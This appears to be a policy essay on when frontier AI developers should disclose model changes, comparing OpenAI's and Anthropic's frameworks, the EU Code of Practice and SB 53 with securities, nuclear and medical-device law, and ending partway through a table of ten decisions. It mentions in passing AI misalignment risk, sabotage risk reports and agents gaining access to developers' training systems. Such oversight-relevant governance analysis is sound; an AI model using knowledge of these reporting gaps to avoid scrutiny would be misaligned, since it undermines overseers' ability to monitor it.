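A large gain on one test often doesn't carry over to others. Fine-tuning one model on carefully cleaned scientific papers improved its results on difficult mathematics benchmarks as much as using more than 67 times the compute, but on some other science and mathematics tests the gain was equivalent to only about 5 times the compute. Training a model to follow instructions made it much better at following them but didn't improve its performance on many other language tasks. More training compute, by contrast, tends to improve performance broadly. There seems to be little recent public testing of whether gains from harnesses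 carry over, and ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether they do because its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Connecting a model to new tools can still add risk even if its general benchmark scores don't improve. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that combined GPT-4 with web search, technical documents and a laboratory robot. From a single instruction, the agent could look up a substance, plan how to make it and write the code to control the equipment, although the model's own knowledge of chemistry had not changed.

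### Wider access and weaker safeguards

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that people who modify a model can raise its risk, even unintentionally, by improving its capabilities or weakening its safety features. The same is true of the original developer.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying abilities but different safeguards and customers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these differences change the risk of misuse.

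Suppose 1,000 people with bad intentions try to use Larkfield's public model for cyberattacks, and its safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so 50 get help. Larkfield then relaxes the safeguards for chosen customers (decision 9), and two people at those companies misuse the model, raising the total to 52. If Larkfield relaxed the safeguards for everyone instead, all 1,000 would get help, an increase of 950. The model's abilities are the same in each case, so a measurement of the added risk would have to include how many people have access, how well Larkfield vets them and how much damage each could do.

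Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected companies gives some idea of what access to a model can do. Epoch AI counted the serious software vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. The companies with access were looking for flaws to fix, but attackers with the same access could have exploited what they found.

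It isn't clear how much of the increase came from the model's abilities. Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits, so companies were searching much harder than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The effect of giving people access depended partly on how much computing power they received, and a report on the model alone would leave that out.

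A large benchmark gain doesn't necessarily bring immediate harm. Epoch AI mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. However, some of those comparisons used the weaker Mythos checkpoint, and the absence of a disaster soon after one launch doesn't show that the risk was small.

### How strongly the evidence supports disclosure

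The case for mandatory disclosure is strongest for large training runs, whether the developer starts from scratch or uses reinforcement learning on an older base model. Their gains appear on many benchmarks and tend to be broader than those from a new tool. A rule that covered only bigger pretraining runs would have missed o1. The case is almost as strong for releasing a newly trained flagship model, because the release makes those gains available to many more people. There is little reason to require a new report when a developer releases a repackaged model, unless the release changes who can use it or for what.

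Checkpoint replacements come next. The Mythos results are only one case, but the capability involved could cause severe harm, and it improved enough to change AISI's view of the frontier. Since many updates do little, the evidence supports requiring a report only when tests show a substantial change. It also supports requiring developers to say which checkpoint they tested.

The effect of a larger inference budget is better documented than that of a new checkpoint, but it is also easier to measure in advance. A developer could test a model once with a very large budget and publish the result. Outsiders would usually learn more from that result than from a notice each time the developer raised the limit, so the case for disclosing each increase is weaker.

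The case for requiring developers to disclose relaxed safeguards rests more on reasoning than on measurement. It is still fairly good, because a developer knows when it is removing a protection, and a short notice about who will get access would take little effort to write.

The case for disclosure is weakest for new harnesses as a group. Their largest gains were measured on narrow tests, some of those gains only correct an earlier underestimate of the model's capabilities, and outsiders can often build an equivalent harness. But when a harness lets a model act somewhere it could not before, such as in a laboratory or on the developer's own training systems, that new access is a reason for disclosure even if no benchmark score changes.

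## How large a change must be, and who decides

Every disclosure proposal needs a test of how large a change must be before developers must disclose it. They already apply such tests to themselves in their safety frameworks.

### Which changes count under developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines which models the company tests for dangerous capabilities. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. The examples are:

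- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agentic system, including an important one that only staff use, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
- any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the existing reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply
- any incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability

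If it is unclear whether a model is covered, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides. The framework's list of covered models is broad, but its last item, updates that bring an unexpected gain, is hard to apply because nobody knows about the gain until someone tests the update. The framework leads mainly to internal tests. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version.

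On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it decides that a model is substantially modified, but the framework never uses that phrase. Its rule for updating a report covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. For other models, the closest thing to a test is a statement that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model. OpenAI could argue that this describes its method, but the statement commits the company to very little.

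Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies more on regular publication. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

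The policy doesn't define "significantly", and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer judges what it means. The 30 days start when the company makes its finding, not when it first uses the model. If Larkfield had the same policy, started using an agent on 1 March and concluded on 1 June that it was significantly riskier than earlier models, it could wait until 1 July to publish its analysis, four months after it began using the agent.

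The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

SB 53 leaves open whether four of Larkfield's decisions are substantial modifications. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks would treat them roughly as follows:

| Larkfield's decision | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
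|---|---|---|
| Swaps in a newer checkpoint (5) | New tests if the gain is unexpectedly significant | Published analysis if the result is significantly more capable than any model already analysed |
| Connects a model to a new harness (7) | New tests if the system substantially advances the frontier | Unclear, because the policy refers to models |
| Raises the inference budget tenfold (8) | Probably nothing new, because OpenAI already aims to test at the highest settings | Unclear, for the same reason |
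| Relaxes a cyber safeguard for chosen customers (9) | New review if the existing safeguards report no longer applies | Probably no separate analysis, because cyberattacks are not among the policy's capability thresholds |

The last row is surprising because Mythos Preview drew much attention for its cyber abilities. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in other documents.

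### When the EU Code requires an updated report

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must keep its model report to the AI Office up to date. OpenAI's restatement of the rule for its European models says it updates a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the model's risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". This could happen if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration materially increases risk, or a serious incident occurs. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, the Code requires it to finish the updated report before putting the changed model on the market.

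OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model.

Under the Code, the test is whether a change weakens the developer's argument that the model is safe enough. Suppose Larkfield has written that its model's cyber risk is acceptable because the model can't complete a long attack without human help. A new harness that lets the model complete such an attack alone would require an update, even if no benchmark score changed. A large gain in mathematics probably wouldn't require one. The same test can cover changes to models, software and safeguards without a separate rule for each.

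Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument. If Larkfield had instead written that the risk was acceptable because its filters block dangerous requests, the model could become much better at hacking without undermining that argument, as long as the filters still worked. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. That list would help a regulator if it named specific events, such as the first time the model completes an attack without human help.

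### Earlier numerical tests

Developers once relied more on numbers. A common measure was effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in algorithms. Using three times as much compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient raises effective compute ninefold. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

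Anthropic's experience with its original 2023 policy shows why such numbers are hard to apply. The policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished three days late because its staff were still improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after considerable further scaling. In one area of risk, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish that margin. It admitted that it couldn't predict the margin confidently with its techniques, and it relied on observation and rough estimates.

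Anthropic later measured how close a model was to danger as well as how much it had changed. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. This is sensible, since a small gain matters more just below a dangerous level than far from it, but it requires a company to know where that level is. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and said the necessary judgements were "more subjective than we would like". It instead committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, a comparison that was easier to apply than the threshold.

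### Whether the developer should set the test

This history supports letting developers write their own tests and having the law hold them to what they write. If a legislature had put the sixfold buffer into a statute in 2023, companies would have had a legal duty a year later that one of the leading developers couldn't confidently meet. Because the buffer was in its own policy, Anthropic could change it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, faster than any legislature could have amended a statute. The May version revised both a threshold for biological and chemical weapons and the rule about analyses between Risk Reports.

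The same speed is the main argument against the arrangement. A company can rewrite a test as soon as it becomes inconvenient, so outsiders can't rely on it for long. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, says OpenAI's 2025 version is better organised than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't say how certain the company has to be that its safeguards work.

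Legally requiring companies to follow their own frameworks should reduce this problem, but companies can choose what to put in the legal document. OpenAI's most useful list of changes is in its Preparedness Framework, which describes practices that may go beyond the law, while the document it wrote for SB 53 has the vague sentence about lighter evaluations. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance documents. A state that enforces only the compliance documents may therefore enforce the weaker commitments.

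Ball's draft federal statute would have let an agency write a more precise test. Another option is to divide the work by how quickly each part goes out of date. Developers could choose the benchmarks, which may last only a year or two, while the law could specify what to compare a changed model with and what to do when the results are uncertain. Those two legal rules can matter more than the benchmark, as the examples below show, and they have little need for revision every few months.

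### The Joint Research Centre's measures of change

In a Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed more exact tests to help identify new models. A disclosure rule could also use these tests.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A tester gives both models tasks graded by difficulty and estimates each model's level in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

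d = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + |new₃ − old₃| + |new₄ − old₄|

Suppose Larkfield updates a model twice, with these invented results:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Distance from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | |
| First update | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Second update | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The distance from the original to the second update is 1.2, the sum of the two steps. The authors chose this formula partly because distances add up this way whenever later changes don't reverse earlier ones. A formula that counted only the largest change in any domain would give 0.4 for the first update, 0.5 for the second and 0.5 for both together, so a regulator using it could miss a series of small improvements.

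The method would need some adjustment for disclosure. It would count a pruned model that got 1.2 points worse as changed just as much as one that got 1.2 points better, though a rule about dangerous gains should mostly ignore declines. Broad domains can also hide a narrow improvement. This is by design, so that a general-purpose model doesn't become legally new just by getting better at a few tasks. For severe risks, however, improvement at a few tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities, may be what matters.

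The second method compares answers question by question. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the tester calculates how much more often they agree than chance would predict:

agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose Larkfield's old and new checkpoints each answer 80 percent of four-choice questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent, so they would agree on about 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, the score is (0.900 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71.

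Here the accuracy hasn't changed, but the models give different answers to one question in ten. That could matter to a hospital that had checked the old model on its own cases. The method can also miss a large gain. Two models may give identical answers to easier questions while the new one does much better on hard ones. If the test contains few hard questions, the score will barely fall. The full method also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, which outsiders often can't see. A simpler version uses only the chosen answers, but it predicts later behaviour less well.

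The third approach is to use proxies, such as the money, compute or data spent on a modification, or the number of parameters it changes. The Commission's one-third rule for companies that modify other developers' models is one example. Proxies take little work to calculate, and a company can often calculate them before it has anything to test. But the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added numbers and use far less compute than retraining all the weights. Adding a skill to a model is also much harder than removing one, so the purpose of the change matters.

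Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend experiments on the most popular methods. Researchers would apply one method at several strengths to several models, measure how the capability profiles change, and check whether the proxy predicts those changes. They would set a limit on the proxy only after doing this. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not carry out this procedure in their study.

The authors leave the thresholds to policymakers, partly because they lacked data on how many altered models would count as new at each threshold. Before choosing one, a regulator could have developers apply the measures to a year's updates to see whether a threshold of, for example, 0.5 would have produced five reports or five hundred.

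### When a doubled success rate may be noise

Chance affects any measured gain. In AISI's cyber tests, one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. A rule based on the success rate would seem to require disclosure because the rate doubled.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. Suppose the checkpoints were equally capable and the 9 successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The successes could fall in 167,960 ways, and in 25,200 of them the older checkpoint has exactly 3, a probability of 0.15. Adding the cases in which the older checkpoint has fewer than 3 gives 0.185. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to about 0.37.

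If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 37 percent of such comparisons. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent before they rule out chance. With 30 attempts per checkpoint and the same success rates (9 of 30 and 18 of 30), it would be about 4 percent.

The ten attempts alone are too few to show whether the newer checkpoint was better. A common way of calculating a 95 percent confidence interval puts the change between a fall of about 12 percentage points and a rise of about 60. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

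A disclosure rule therefore has to cover cases where the evidence is unclear. If Larkfield had to report only a statistically proven gain, it could run ten attempts, find nothing conclusive and avoid a report. A rule could instead require disclosure unless the tests rule out a gain of a given size. Larkfield would then have a reason to test more, because a small test would rarely rule out a gain that size. OpenAI has already treated models as crossing one of its own thresholds when it couldn't rule out that they had.

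The drawback is that long cyber tests are expensive because they use a great deal of computing power. Testers can learn more from each attempt by recording how many steps a model completed, not only whether it finished. A company could also publish an inconclusive result in a sentence or two, and write a full report only when it had confirmed a gain.

### Small gains on a capability index

A threshold can miss a large gain that arrives in small steps, as it did with Larkfield's weekly checkpoints. The same problem appears in OpenAI's real releases on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The table lists OpenAI releases that each set a new company record, starting with GPT-5. Suppose a law required disclosure of any gain of at least 3 points, and OpenAI had already disclosed GPT-5.

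| Model | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last disclosed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | **3.3** | **3.8** |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 1.7 | **4.1** |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 2.7 | **3.4** |

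If the law compares each model with the previous release, only GPT-5.2 needs a disclosure. OpenAI's best score then rises another 7.5 points, more than twice the threshold, without requiring another disclosure. If the law instead compares each model with the last one disclosed, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro also need disclosures, because small gains can't accumulate indefinitely without being disclosed.

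The results are still sensitive to small errors. Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so an unchanged model's score can shift. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. A shift of 0.4 points would be enough to bring GPT-5.2's gain over GPT-5 Pro below 3 points, and the previous-release rule would then require no disclosures. Under the other rule, GPT-5.5 Pro exceeds the threshold by only 0.4 points. A regulator could reduce this problem by using scores from the same edition for both models and having developers report any gain within half a point of the threshold.

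Two of the three disclosures under the last-disclosed rule would concern Pro versions. GPT-5.5 Pro's extra 2.7 points came from more computing power for each answer, not from new weights. If OpenAI had been required to measure GPT-5.5 at its highest setting from the start, the report on GPT-5.5 would have included the gain. The Preparedness Framework already calls for tests at the highest settings, with the best available harness and with refusals almost entirely removed.

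A law that used the last-disclosed rule would do better to apply it separately to each dangerous capability, because a general index can hide a change in one severe risk. However, measurements of a single capability usually rest on fewer tests, so they are noisier.

### Three baselines for marginal risk

The choice of comparison matters even more for marginal risk, because a developer can compare a new model with its own previous model, with rivals' models, or with a world without such AI.

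The simplest baseline is the developer's last model, because the developer has both models and can test them in the same way. But if the baseline moves with every release, small increases in risk can accumulate, just as small gains on the index do. Using the last disclosed model as the baseline solves this problem within one company.

It doesn't solve the problem across companies. Suppose Larkfield and two rivals take turns releasing models, and each release adds 2 percent to the existing risk. After each company has released five models, the total risk has grown by about 35 percent (1.02¹⁵ ≈ 1.35).

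Comparing a model with rivals' models still makes sense for some decisions, such as whether to release it. If attackers can easily use an equally dangerous model from another company, Larkfield may achieve little by withholding its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the rival had done so, conclude that relaxing the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far companies can weaken safeguards in response to rivals, but they don't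 prevent it. If a rival blocks 80 percent of dangerous requests, a company that had blocked 95 percent could drop to 81 percent and still be more protective. It would have to argue that this adds little risk because attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. That argument fails if the rival's model is weaker, costs more or is harder to get.

Anthropic handles the comparison mainly through reporting. In its Risk Reports, it has to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, it also has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role in that decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,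 an independent body that helps oversee the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that this allows Anthropic to signal that industry-level risk is unacceptably high while still going ahead.

For disclosure, that is a better use of the comparison than treating it as grounds for an exemption. A rival's equally dangerous model may justify letting Larkfield release its own, but it doesn't excuse Larkfield from disclosure. Officials may need the information more when several companies have the same capability.

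A fixed baseline shows the total change most clearly, and it doesn't move when a rival releases something dangerous. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. Its threshold for AI research uses what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

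Fixed baselines become less useful as triggers over time. Once a model clearly gives much more help than 2021 tools, its successors probably will too, and the comparison no longer separates important updates from trivial ones. The comparison also becomes harder to test, because researchers have to recreate the help a person could have had years earlier. A workable rule could compare each new model with the last disclosed one to decide when a report is due, and require the report to include a comparison with the fixed baseline as well. The developer could add a comparison with rivals' models if it wanted to explain why it had gone ahead.

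### How early a developer can foresee a gain

A duty that applies before a training run ends must rely on a forecast of the gain. Developers have long wanted to make such forecasts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed forecasting catastrophic risks among its purposes, and the 2025 version provides for testing a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

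Scaling laws help developers forecast the results of large pretraining runs, but not when a particular dangerous skill will appear. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently predict its safety buffer. It thought the risk was small because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon. The effect depends on the new data as well as the amount of training.

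OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how late a company may recognise an important gain. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that tests "over the past few days" had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Staff may have expected a large gain much earlier, but the tests and expert assessments behind this conclusion came after the model existed.

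A law's wording can allow for uncertain forecasts. Suppose Larkfield plans its large reinforcement-learning run (decision 2) and estimates a 30 percent chance that the model will gain at least 10 points on a cyber benchmark, the level the law treats as substantial. If the law required disclosure of decisions "likely" to bring a substantial gain, Larkfield could say that such a gain was not likely and report nothing. If the law instead used OpenAI's phrase, a "plausible chance", Larkfield would probably have to report. If Larkfield planned ten such runs and its estimate was accurate, it would file ten notices under the "plausible chance" wording, about seven of them for runs that did not bring a substantial gain.

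Seven unnecessary notices would be acceptable if each was a paragraph, but not if each was a system card. This favours requiring a short notice when a substantial gain is plausible, and a full report only after tests have found one or failed to rule it out. Larkfield could include its forecast in the notice and the actual result in its next regular report. After a few runs, officials would know whether its forecasts were accurate and whether it tended to underestimate gains that required disclosure.

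Developers also have natural points at which they can replace a forecast with a measurement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use. A company that follows this process will have fresh evidence about a model before its staff start relying on the model. A law could use the first review to confirm or correct the forecast, months before a release report would be due.

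## Whether a duty to report major decisions can be applied and enforced

A company that must disclose any decision likely to bring a "substantial" gain has to judge what counts as substantial. Critics say this leaves developers guessing and lets regulators dispute their judgement with hindsight after something has gone wrong. Supporters reply that companies in other industries routinely comply with equally open-ended wording.

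According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), specific rules give companies more certainty than broad principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles for frontier AI, supervise closely how developers apply them, and add rules over time. This recommendation assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that someone who doubts these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

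American securities, nuclear and medical-device law all use open wording to decide when a company must tell someone about an event or a change.

### Material events at public companies

Securities law relies on the word "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. During merger talks, Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was negotiating. It argued that merger talks become material only when the companies agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this clear rule and held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of the event against its likely magnitude, so merger talks can be material even when the merger is unlikely.

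The same reasoning would cover Larkfield's reinforcement-learning run, with its 30 percent chance of a large cyber gain, even though that gain isn't likely.

The Court said in *Basic* that a company doesn't have a duty to disclose a fact just because it is material. Many of the duties come from Form 8-K, which lists events that a public company must report, mostly within four business days. These events include bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a director or senior executive. A company can recognise most of these without having to judge whether they are material. Other items require that judgement. For example, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

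Managers, usually with lawyers, make the first decision about whether an event must be disclosed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to have procedures that bring important information to the people who decide on disclosure. It doesn't require companies to file a written reason each time they decide an event is immaterial.

In late 2014, Yahoo's security staff learned that hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts, but investors heard about it only in September 2016, when Yahoo was selling its main business to Verizon. Altaba, the company that remained after the sale, paid $35 million in 2018 to settle the SEC's charges. According to the SEC, Yahoo's senior managers and lawyers had failed to properly investigate the breach or consider whether to disclose it. A more precise definition of "material" would not have helped much, because the company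 never seriously considered whether the breach met the existing one.

### Changes at nuclear plants

Nuclear law is closer to the AI problem because it deals with changes to something already in use. Each American plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and how accidents could happen. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out when the operator can change the plant or its procedures, or run a new test, without first getting a licence amendment.

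The old rule could require approval for any increase in the probability of an accident, however small. The Commission revised it in 1999 to permit minimal increases. Under the revised rule, an operator needs approval if a change would:

- bring more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report already analyses
- bring more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
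- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of analysis on which the report relies

"Minimal" is as vague as "substantial", but industry guidance that the Commission endorsed makes it more exact. The guidance treats an increase in a calculated radiation dose as minimal if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 15, a change can add 1 unit. The next change starts from 16, so it can add only 0.9. The permitted increase keeps shrinking, but small changes can still add up, and ten changes of the maximum size would reduce the margin from 10 units to about 3.5.

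The operator first decides whether a change needs approval. If it evaluates a change and decides that approval isn't needed, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why, and it must send the Commission a summary of these evaluations at least every two years. An inspector who disagrees can examine what the operator knew and how it reasoned at the time, which answers much of the complaint about hindsight.

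The San Onofre plant in California shows that a written evaluation can still be wrong. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors with redesigned ones, after concluding under section 50.59 that the new design didn't need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. Edison closed both reactors permanently in 2013. The Commission's Inspector General later criticised how the agency had inspected Edison's evaluation. A full review might not have prevented the failure, because the manufacturer's computer model was wrong about the conditions that made the tubes vibrate.

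### Modified medical devices

The maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually gets clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker must file a new submission if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". "Could" is a lower standard than "likely", as is OpenAI's "plausible chance".

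The manufacturer first decides whether a change to a cleared device requires a new submission to the FDA. FDA guidance from 2017 provides flowcharts and worked examples for this decision, and a separate document covers software. The manufacturer is supposed to compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, so a series of small changes can together require a new submission. If the manufacturer decides not to submit, it records the reasons in its own files, where FDA inspectors can read them later.

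In 2022 Congress added another option, the predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans could retrain it regularly if each version meets a stated level of accuracy.

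In 2010 Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass into the small intestine, after deciding under the ordinary rule that the redesign needed no new clearance. The FDA later told the company that clearance was required. Hospitals linked outbreaks of drug-resistant infections to these instruments, which were hard to clean. Other manufacturers' duodenoscopes had cleaning problems too, so the missing submission was not the only cause. But a submission would have given FDA reviewers a chance to ask about cleaning before hospitals bought the new design.

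### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate whether a change makes a failure more likely. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI agent with a new harness will attack an outside computer. A nuclear operator also starts from an approved analysis of its own plant. The model reports that the EU's Code of Practice requires are the closest equivalent in AI, but developers have little experience writing them.

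Securities lawyers can use decades of court decisions and share prices to judge whether news was material. If a company's shares fall by 20 percent after an announcement, the news was probably material. When a developer discloses a gain in a model's cyber abilities, there is no price for those abilities to check in the same way.

*Basic*'s balance of probability and magnitude is also harder to use when the possible harm is enormous. If Larkfield thinks a new harness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack, the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is $10,000. Current tests can't reliably distinguish these probabilities, so two careful people's estimates of the expected loss could differ by a factor of 100.

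Medical devices are easier to regulate because each has an intended use against which the manufacturer can test changes. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer might replace it every few weeks. A plan that works for tumour-detection software would have to cover far more possible failures if it were applied to a general-purpose model.

The AI duty is easier to accept, and a precise threshold matters less, because a developer that crosses it would only have to write a report. A nuclear operator or device maker that crosses its threshold may have to wait months for permission.

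### The ten decisions under four rules

The table applies four rules to Larkfield's ten decisions. The release rule is California's SB 53. The rule on training or internal use requires companies to give notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and to report any significant change in their internal use of a model. The major-decision rule is Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The voluntary review is the federal process under Executive Order 14409, as companies have described it. A decision is marked "caught" if the rule covers it or probably would. For the voluntary review, "caught" means only that officials have invited developers to come forward.

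| No. | Decision | Release | Training or internal use | Major decision | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a large pretraining run | Missed: no deployment | Caught: above 10²⁶ FLOP | Caught: aims at a large gain | Missed: no model to test yet |
| 2 | Starts a large reinforcement-learning run on an old base | Missed: no deployment | Unclear: may or may not count the base model's compute | Caught: such runs have brought large gains | Missed: no finished model to test |
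| 3 | Lets an unreleased model work as an internal agent | Missed: no third party has access | Caught: new internal use | Caught: new access adds risk | Missed: no release planned |
| 4 | Releases a new flagship | Caught: new frontier model | Missed: release isn't a trigger | Caught: many more users | Caught: the kind of model officials want to see |
| 5 | Swaps in a newer checkpoint | Unclear: depends on Larkfield's framework | Unclear: depends on whether staff rely on it | Unclear: depends on the gain | Unclear: may not be a new model |
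| 6 | Releases a small distilled model | Unclear: depends on whether the teacher's compute counts | Missed: small run, outside customers | Unclear: spreads an existing ability | Missed: weaker than the flagship |
| 7 | Connects a model to a new harness | Unclear: depends on Larkfield's framework | Unclear: depends on whether staff rely on it | Unclear: depends on the harness | Unclear: same weights |
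| 8 | Raises the inference budget tenfold | Unclear: depends on Larkfield's framework | Unclear: depends on whether staff rely on it | Caught: usually improves results | Unclear: same weights |
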